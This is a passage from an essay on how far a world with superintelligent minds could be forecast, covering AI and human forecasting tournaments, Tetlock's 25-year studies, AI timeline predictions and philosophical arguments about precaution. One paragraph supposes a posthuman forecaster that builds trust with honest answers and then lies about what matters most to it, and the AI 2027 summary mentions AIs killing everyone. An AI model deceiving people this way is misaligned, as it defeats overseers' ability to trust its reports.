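where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores in the first two columns below. The last column shows what each score would mean on a question where the humans gave the right answer a probability of 50%.

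| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI for research. He works with an AI forecasting company, and only a year earlier he doubted that such systems could compete with the best people.

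AI systems are now roughly level with the best humans on questions that mostly resolve within months. It is less clear how far a better mind could surpass them. ForecastBench also reports a score on which, according to Epoch AI, 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. In July the superforecasters scored 69.3% and a model from the firm Lightning Rod scored 67.7%, so even the best humans were less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

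Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the remaining forecasting error can't be eliminated, because events such as elections depend partly on chance, and they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them about most things, discusses this prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He couldn't find a decisive reply and expects results from the next year or two to settle the question.

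In some systems, we can work out how little a better mind would improve forecasts. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the air a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because the errors would return to their original size after about ten doublings. A superintelligence with much better instruments might forecast the weather weeks further ahead than we can, but not years. If history sometimes depends on events as small as William III's horse stumbling on a molehill, a similar limit may apply to some political forecasts.

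Forecasts about the distant future are also hard to check. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, a second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and all three may rest on the same assumptions. The first AI's explanation described the target as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so its estimate seems to leave out the development that could make the years before 2040 unlike the past.

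### When people act on the forecast

A published forecast can change what it describes. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and some voters react by supporting whoever is behind. The candidate's real share is then

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

A forecast can change the result it predicts, as it would if a candidate's share of the vote were 80% minus half the share a pollster forecast. If the pollster announces 80%, the candidate gets only 40%. But the equation p = 0.8 − 0.5p has a solution, about 53%, and the pollster can publish that forecast and be right. In 1954 Herbert Simon proved that such a figure always exists if a small change in the forecast can produce only a small change in the result. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani independently proved much the same thing. A clever enough forecaster can therefore often allow for people's reactions.

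Sudden reactions are harder to allow for. In an imaginary town, everybody stays at home if the forecast is that more than half of them will go to the beach, and otherwise everybody goes. Any figure the forecaster publishes will be wrong. She could still predict correctly if she kept her answer to herself, so this is a limit on public forecasts rather than on knowledge.

In other cases, any one of several forecasts would come true if it were announced. If a mind that everyone trusts announces that a bank will fail, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, but the bank will survive if the mind announces that it is safe. A posthuman mind in this position would make the future easier to predict partly by choosing it, and its accuracy would not be evidence that it had chosen well.

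### Equally able minds

A mind that can forecast humans may still struggle to forecast its peers. Alice, in the earlier example, needed slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him exactly. If Bob is also trying to predict Alice exactly, he needs slightly more than she has. They can't each have more than the other, so at least one of them has to settle for rough predictions. They could make themselves easier to predict by committing to simple policies, as two countries do when they sign a treaty, but rivals often have good reasons not to.

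Competition between good forecasters can make some things less predictable. The economist Paul Samuelson proved a version of this in 1965, in *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. If traders can see that a price will rise tomorrow, they buy today, which raises the price until no foreseeable rise is left. As traders get better at forecasting, the remaining price changes look more random.

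Something similar has begun to happen among AI forecasters. The founder of one company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said it couldn't do so again because it had already made the easy profits and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. This competition makes it harder for traders to profit, but it helps outsiders, who can get a good forecast for free by reading the market price. A posthuman economy might likewise have prices that anyone could learn from even though no one could beat them, provided that it still had public markets and that people understood what was being traded.

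### Whose horizon?

In 1997, Clemmensen defined the singularity as the point in the future beyond which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied on September 1 that such a singularity would be relative to an observer and a moment. If he could make a meaningful prediction about the later world, the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power was exploding and change was immensely fast. He preferred to use "singularity" for the explosion itself and to call the limit of prediction "the horizon". He hoped the milder word would give people less of an excuse to close their minds.

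Chislenko made a similar suggestion in the 1998 debate. He thought that most people had already lost track of where civilisation was going, but that large research organisations might come to understand the whole system better than anyone had before. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, and because different people would reach such a horizon at different points and never locate it exactly.

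Bostrom and Chislenko seem right about this, so the two claims that the future can't be forecast are incomplete until we say who is forecasting. A singleton with a fixed goal might know a good deal about the world ten thousand years ahead, because it had already decided what to do. Its subjects could know some of the same things just by noticing that nobody could challenge it. A rival as capable as the singleton might be much less sure of the future than those subjects, because the struggle between the two minds would still be undecided.

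How far ahead people can forecast also depends on whether they believe better forecasters. Alexander asked his two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had put a lot of money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, since they have been tested mostly on short-term, ordinary questions, but people could make the same objection to any forecast about the distant future.

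People would sometimes be wise to distrust a posthuman forecaster. If it had aims of its own, it could answer many checkable questions honestly and then lie about the one that mattered most to it, so people would have to judge its motives as well as its record.

Forecasters today don't know which order will win or whether they would want its rulers, and they can't consult posthuman minds, which don't exist yet. As existing AI systems improve, they may help forecasters see somewhat further ahead. But if lock-in is what eventually makes the future predictable, most of the benefit will go to people born after it, who may be able to say with confidence who will rule in ten thousand years.

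## What does the record of long-range forecasting show?

If lock-in does make the future easy to predict one day, it will come too late to help today's forecasters, who have to rely on their own skill. One way to judge that skill is to check how many predictions made decades ago came true. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, using forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that he learned very little, mostly because the forecasters had not stated their predictions clearly enough to be fairly tested.

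Many of the predictions were too vague to judge clearly. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another from the same year was that a central store of data with "wide access" would be running between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Some old forecasts were precise, and a few of those were good. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the real figure was a little over 6.1 billion.

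Even the precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so Muehlhauser couldn't check their calibration. He usually couldn't tell how hard the questions had been either, because he seldom found a comparison with a simple rule such as "the trend will continue". As far as he could tell, the people who ran the most famous forecasting exercises never checked their forecasts afterwards. So most arguments about long-range forecasting, whether optimistic or pessimistic, rest on anecdotes about famous successes or failures.

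### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked political experts for probabilities on precise questions, mostly about the next one, three or five years, and scored their answers. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and economic performance, they also had trouble beating the assumption that things would happen as often as they had in the past. However, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

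The experts' accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, but Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Five-year questions also can't show how accurate forecasts are at 25 years, though some readers took the decline to mean that forecasting is hopeless beyond five.

Tetlock had also put some 25-year questions to a few people, and the last of these came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to test a nuclear weapon and openly declare that it had one. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same, and also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Each of them gave one probability for the next 5 years, one for the next 10 and one for the next 25. Here are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

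| Forecaster | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always predicts no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always predicts the true rate of change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last row is for an imaginary forecaster who is hard to beat because they know in advance how often change will occur, though not where. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists still beat this forecaster easily. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, though, specialists did no better than anyone else.

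In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build nuclear weapons but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster made exceptions for South Asia and North Korea, where sanctions were too weak to overcome nationalism. India and Pakistan seemed about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea seemed five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

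This is evidence that some people can forecast some questions 25 years ahead, but it is weaker than the table suggests. Only three countries changed their status, and two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, count twice because the forecasters judged them in both years. When Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the specialists' lead could be luck, they treated the scores on 126 combinations of country, year and period as separate pieces of evidence. They admit to other weaknesses, including small samples and a scale that made forecasters round any chance below 10% to 0 or 10%. They also deliberately chose things that change slowly, and history was fairly calm during those years.

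The study also found a mistake that forecasters could learn to avoid. If the chance of an event is f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a border changing in the next five years should therefore see a 67% chance over 25 years, unless she expects the danger to fall. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more didn't raise their estimates enough. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, which may partly explain why they did well.

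Tetlock and colleagues then asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. In 1997, the nuclear specialists had thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and because none occurred, they scored better on that question too. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, both very poor scores. So a forecaster can have an excellent record over many years and still be badly wrong about the event that matters most.

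The 1997 forecaster cited sanctions, nationalism and the watchfulness of the United States and Israel, all of which still existed 25 years later. Posthuman minds might leave none of these in place. The study therefore gives us some reason to trust long-range forecasts about a world whose main institutions survive, but Vinge wanted people to stop assuming that they will.

### Always twenty years away

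Most old forecasts about AI are about when it will arrive, not what it will do. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and 15 of them had already passed without any such machine. About a third fell between 16 and 25 years after the person made the prediction. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within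 five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, but it rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. As a result, I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

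| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups clearly differ, although the numbers in each are small. AGI researchers may know something that others don't, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this as a plausible source of bias towards early dates, along with exciting predictions being easier to publish.

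Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect poor forecasts whoever made them. People get better at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI does. They also distinguished "grind" (steady work by many people) from "insight". Managers can often estimate how long a video game will take to make, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because the proof may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. Anyone who forecasts that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed is assuming that only grind is left.

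### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give forecasters better conditions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament on world politics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Participants made forecasts for various dates up to 2100, explained their reasoning, and then spent four months discussing it, with the chance to earn money by persuading others.

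The Forecasting Research Institute published the overall results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The Economist reported the figures for AI, and Digital Watch quotes them in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* A "catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
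|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months of argument. If the estimates had converged, we might have taken the result as the best available guess. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of anyone proving them wrong. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

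The format may also have been at fault. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants remembered waiting more than a week for replies and arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One recalled spending about ninety minutes on a single forecast about pandemics.

It is also unclear how representative the experts were. Another reader of the announcement noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI. People who already feared AI may therefore have been more likely to join, which would have made the experts' median too high.

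The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. The effect on superforecasters is probably much smaller, because they are more used to small probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Even a tenfold effect would be larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

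Unlike earlier exercises, the tournament produced precise forecasts that researchers could score within a few years. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Several were about AI, and the table covers four that concerned particular tests or competitions. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

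| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and the superforecasters were further off. On a yes-or-no question, assigning a 2.3% probability to an event that then happens gives a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

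These four results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. They probably all reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are not four independent tests. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

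The institute had hoped to use short-term scores to decide whose views about 2100 to believe, but the most accurate participants were as worried about the end of the century as the least accurate. This may change as more questions come due, but for now a forecaster's success at predicting benchmarks hardly helps us judge her estimate of the probability of extinction.

The participants beat members of the public by a wide margin. But individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the present trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The rules are therefore a poor guide to an event that matters because it would break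 trends.

### The dates in 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The project will last three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Repeating questions lets the institute see how respondents' views change.

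The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the panel's eighth survey, run in April and May 2026. One question was about AI that can outperform a top professional (at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date for such AI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

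Those dates assume that AI arrives before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, AI is as likely as not to have arrived only by the later date at which the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall even-odds date is somewhere in the late 2050s. This is rough, because medians of different answers needn't fit together exactly. The dates 2047 and 2050 are also 21 and 24 years after 2026, so both fall inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular. Predictions in that range have a poor record, though that doesn't make these two wrong.

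The question will be settled by whether most of the panel agree that such AI exists, so forecasters are predicting other people's opinions as well as the technology. The institute had already revised its first report on the panel after a critic objected to its handling of a similar question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s*, a post about that report, raises a different complaint: people had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and could not answer "none of these".

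One of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

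The most relevant question was about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans, which was Vinge's analogy for the singularity. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. So both groups took seriously the possibility that, within 14 years, AI would cause a change as large as Vinge described. But they were forecasting its size, and someone can be confident that a change will be enormous without knowing what the world will look like afterwards.

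### What a trend can't tell us

Trends in AI have often been easier to forecast than particular events. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single index. In a data insight of September 2026, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a forecaster could have extended that line to get a rough idea of what to expect next. But even this trend was a good guide only for a time. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had beaten the trend.

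Forecasts of some other trends failed sooner. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had built a model to estimate when people could afford enough computing power to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model relies on forecasts of how quickly computing gets cheaper and how much companies spend on it. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 2022 tournament's forecasts of both had already turned out wrong, as had Cotra's own forecast of the price of computing.

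The same summary gives an example of how people could agree on trends and still disagree widely about their consequences. When researchers put the superforecasters' predictions about computing into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%, about a ninth of the model's figure. The two answers can be consistent, because a superforecaster might think that the model is wrong or that plentiful computing isn't enough.

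Someone who knew the index's exact 2026 value in 2024 would have known that AI systems would be much better at tests, but couldn't have worked out from that number alone who would own the systems, which jobs they would do or whether voters would turn against data centres. Most people want answers to these sorts of questions about the world after a superintelligence.

### Vinge's window

Vinge's 1993 forecast is nearly old enough to score. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005. By December 2026, with four years of the window left, AI systems had beaten human experts to important results in mathematics and computer science, but nobody had built a superintelligence.

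Vinge's forecast will be awkward to score whatever happens, for the reasons Muehlhauser gives. "Surprised" might mean that Vinge gave the dates outside his window a 5% chance or a 30% chance. If no greater-than-human intelligence arrives by the end of 2030, his Brier score would be about 0.90 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. People may also disagree about whether it has arrived, since "greater than human" could mean better at most things, at everything, or at designing the next machine.

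Even so, Vinge's forecast looks better now than it did for many years. Its window of 12 to 37 years ahead covered the popular range of 16 to 25 years but also allowed for a much longer wait. Some experts on the 2026 panel would still bet against him, since the panel's median forecast gave only a 25% chance of AI at the level of top professionals by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. That milestone is arguably lower than Vinge's.

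In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge also named a shift from deterministic software engineering towards biological methods as a sign to watch for. This has held up well. Programmers once wrote explicit rules for machines to follow, but the leading AI systems are now networks loosely inspired by the brain. Engineers train them on huge amounts of data and then have to study them to find out what they can do, a bit like breeding a plant and then seeing how it grows.

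Vinge deserves only some credit for this. In 1965, Good already expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use artificial neural circuits, and researchers were working on such networks in 1998. Vinge gave no date or probability, and "biological methods" is loose enough to cover several other things that might have happened, such as computers made of living cells. The sign also concerns how people would reach the singularity, so its accuracy tells us little about whether he was right that nobody can know what the singularity would be like.

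### Where the scenarios thin out

Some writers have tried to describe the change in far more detail. The best-known recent attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research until it creates superintelligence, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up.

"AI 2027" describes the year 2027 almost month by month, with numbers for computing power and research speed. It then splits into two endings and covers whole years at a time. In one, the companies race ahead and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the other, people slow down and regain control, and a small group ends up with enormous power over a rich and peaceful world. "AI 2027" warns readers that its later parts are much less certain.

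This seems honest, and it fits the weak unforecastability claim well. The scenario fills a year with events involving AI companies and governments, but it leaves open whether anybody would be alive five years after superintelligence took charge. Even so, both endings include a rapid build-up of robots and industry and an expansion into space, which would be useful to minds with almost any goal.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. Other forecasters made similar changes. In 2025, almost everyone moved their dates later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

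It is good to change a forecast when new evidence comes in, and these forecasters do so publicly. But if a forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, the direction of its next change shouldn't be predictable. When forecasts across the whole field swing back and forth together, forecasters may be overreacting to the latest models.

By the middle of 2026, the *AI 2027* team's forecasts had become slightly more stable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their dates only slightly earlier and said that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. One milestone they forecast is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a good forecasting target because it's fairly concrete and should come before superintelligence, so people will be able to score the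 forecast while there is still time to learn from the result.

### Forecasts nobody has scored

No posthuman mind exists yet, so nobody has a record, good or bad, of forecasting a world that contains one. The track records of the nuclear specialists, the superforecasters and the AI experts all come from a world that humans run.

Some of the forecasts people care about most, such as those of human extinction, may never produce a fair record, because people can score them only if humanity survives, and survival always favours the lower estimates. If humans are still here in 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI will score better than the experts' 3%, even if 3% was exactly the right estimate.

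Conditional forecasts can partly make up for the lack of a record. People can say now what they expect to follow if AI reaches some milestone, and others can score those predictions if it does. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how progress and its effects on society would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. When the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled. Much of their calm about AI evidently came from doubting that it would reach that level soon.

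Tetlock and colleagues describe a dispute about long-range forecasting that closely resembles the one about posthuman minds. "Radical Skeptics" think such forecasting is futile because tiny causes can change the course of history, while "Moderate Meliorists" think some topics remain predictable for decades. The Meliorists argue that giving no weight to people with good forecasting records requires certainty that some abrupt break has made the past useless as a guide.

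Vinge's strong claim depends on such a break affecting every question. We can't rule this out from the record, because no break of that size occurred between 1988 and 2022. But the record is a reason to ask for more than a general warning that everything will be different. People gave similar warnings about politics, and the nuclear specialists still beat a forecaster who knew the true rate of change.

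The record also suggests how the weak claim might work in practice. In Tetlock's data, the average Brier score for borders started at about 0.03 and rose by about 0.005 for each year a forecaster looked ahead. If it kept rising at that rate, forecasts would be as bad as always answering 50% after about 44 years. For nuclear weapons, where the score rose by only 0.002 a year, the non-specialists' forecasts would take about 110 years to become that bad. If posthuman minds made history move ten times faster, those horizons would shrink to about 4 and 11 years. Three time points are far too few to support a real estimate, and a sudden change in who runs the world would do more than speed things up. But on this crude calculation, the near future could still be forecast in a faster world, and some topics could be forecast further ahead than others.

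The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030, which is also the last year of Vinge's window. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he does, forecasters will be able to start building a record of dated predictions about what happens after AGI.

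## How can people decide when the outcome cannot be forecast?

People who might create a posthuman mind have to decide before any such record exists. Bostrom objected to the strong unforecastability claim on practical grounds, because it would leave them with no reason to steer the transition one way rather than another.

Bostrom's objection makes the strong claim unwelcome but doesn't refute it, because needing a forecast doesn't make one possible. The objection works better against people who accept the claim and campaign anyway. Someone who urges companies to give the first superintelligence humane values must believe that those values would affect what happens later, and that is already useful knowledge about the later world.

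His conclusion is also a little too sweeping. Suppose a stranger offers to permanently replace a village's decent well with an untested spring. Even if the villagers know nothing about the spring, knowing that the well keeps them alive may be reason enough to refuse. Similarly, people who accept the strong claim could oppose creating any posthuman mind, since they can forecast a world without one about as well as they ever could, though they couldn't have a view about which posthuman mind to create.

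### The posthuman impasse

Roden describes a similar bind, which he calls "the posthuman impasse". People whose technology might produce posthumans could "account" for them, by assessing how good or bad it would be to create them, or "discount" them, by considering only the effects on humans and modestly enhanced people. Discounting is easy but irresponsible. Accounting seems obligatory because the stakes are so high, but it may be impossible if the posthumans are alien enough.

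Better forecasts might still leave people unable to decide. Roden says we can't assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. If posthumans differed from us as much as we differ from other primates, we might know exactly what their world would contain and still be unable to judge it fairly.

The impasse would be easier to escape if humans had an essence. Suppose that nothing could be human without the capacity to choose its own way of life. Then humans who lost that capacity would become posthuman, and we could judge this way of becoming posthuman by judging the loss. Roden, who rejects human essences, compares this method to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. The method would also be one-sided, because it would leave out anything posthumans had gained.

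His own way out goes roughly like this:

1. We can't evaluate posthumans now, because their important features probably emerge only when a disconnection happens.
2. After a disconnection, people may be in a better position to evaluate them.
3. We have an interest, and probably a duty, in evaluating the posthumans that our technology might produce.
4. So we have an interest in helping to bring posthumans about, or in becoming posthuman ourselves where this would help us to understand them.

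The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this optimism somewhat surprising after all the worries that Roden raises earlier in his book.

The last step doesn't follow. A chemist thinking of making a new nerve agent has a duty to consider what it would do. If she decides not to make it, she does nothing wrong by leaving the question unanswered. Our duty to evaluate posthumans likewise exists because we might create them, so it can't be a reason to create them.

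Becoming posthuman is also a flawed way to find out whether it is worthwhile, because a person's values might change along with her mind, and her approval afterwards might then be weak evidence. Similarly, if a drug made everyone who took it glad to have taken it, their enthusiasm would reveal very little about whether to take it.

### Precaution and irreversible experiments

Roden expects opponents to appeal to the precautionary principle. It has no standard wording, but every version puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something possibly disastrous than on people who want to stop them. If the important features of a disconnection can't be inferred in advance, nobody can show before it happens that it will go well. So the principle seems to rule out what Roden recommends.

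Roden replies that this depends on how strict the principle is. If it rules out every technology whose long-range effects are at all uncertain, it rules out nearly everything, including giving up a technology, because that has uncertain effects too. A sensible version would require some evidence of possible harm before anyone acts, and people would then "flag" suspicious lines of research. But on his view, this evidence won't appear until the technology is almost ready to produce a disconnection, so even cautious people would have to develop it that far to recognise the danger.

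Getting close enough to recognise a danger is different from going through with it. Suppose that a posthuman world is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that a world without posthumans is worth 0. If people could create posthumans, look at the result and undo it if it was bad, the experiment would be worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

If people can't undo a choice that is equally likely to gain or lose 100 units of value, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. They learn just as much as they would if they could undo it, but they can no longer use what they learn to reverse the choice.

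Roden could answer that the first disconnection would help people to predict later ones of the same type. That is true as long as the first one leaves somebody in a position to decide about the second. He also thinks a disconnection might be slow or partial. For instance, a few people might acquire a wordless way of thinking and still be able to talk to everyone else. This seems a far better experiment because it stops short of a full disconnection. Fully disconnected posthumans wouldn't need us, so nobody could count on ending an experiment that produced them.

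Some versions of precaution don't require a warning sign before people act. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear". *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* explains that people following it give pessimistic predictions more weight than optimistic ones, though not so much that nothing else counts. That would let them act on a frightening possibility with no precedent. But they may have frightening predictions about either choice. Roden notes that we depend so heavily on technology that giving it up might be as disastrous as any alternative. Someone who fears both a hostile superintelligence and a plague that only a superintelligence could stop still has to judge which is more likely.

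### When every act has unknown effects

People face a version of this problem even without posthuman minds. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story that Johann Kühberger, as a boy, rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Any act may have effects that last for centuries and may matter far more than the ones anybody had in mind. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we have no good reason to think that an act's long-run effects are better or worse than those of the alternative.

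Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones and thinks the simple ones are no great problem. In a simple case, helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might not helping her. You have no reason to think either outcome more likely, so you can ignore both and help her.

A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good. If they are right, unknown effects don't cancel out when one act changes the world much more than the other. Creating a posthuman mind might change almost everything, whereas crossing a road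 with somebody changes very little.

In complex cases, you have specific reasons to expect long-run effects, but those reasons point in different directions. Mogensen's example is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets look like the obvious choice, because the charity evaluator GiveWell put the Against Malaria Foundation's cost of saving a young child's life at about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on granting one child's wish.

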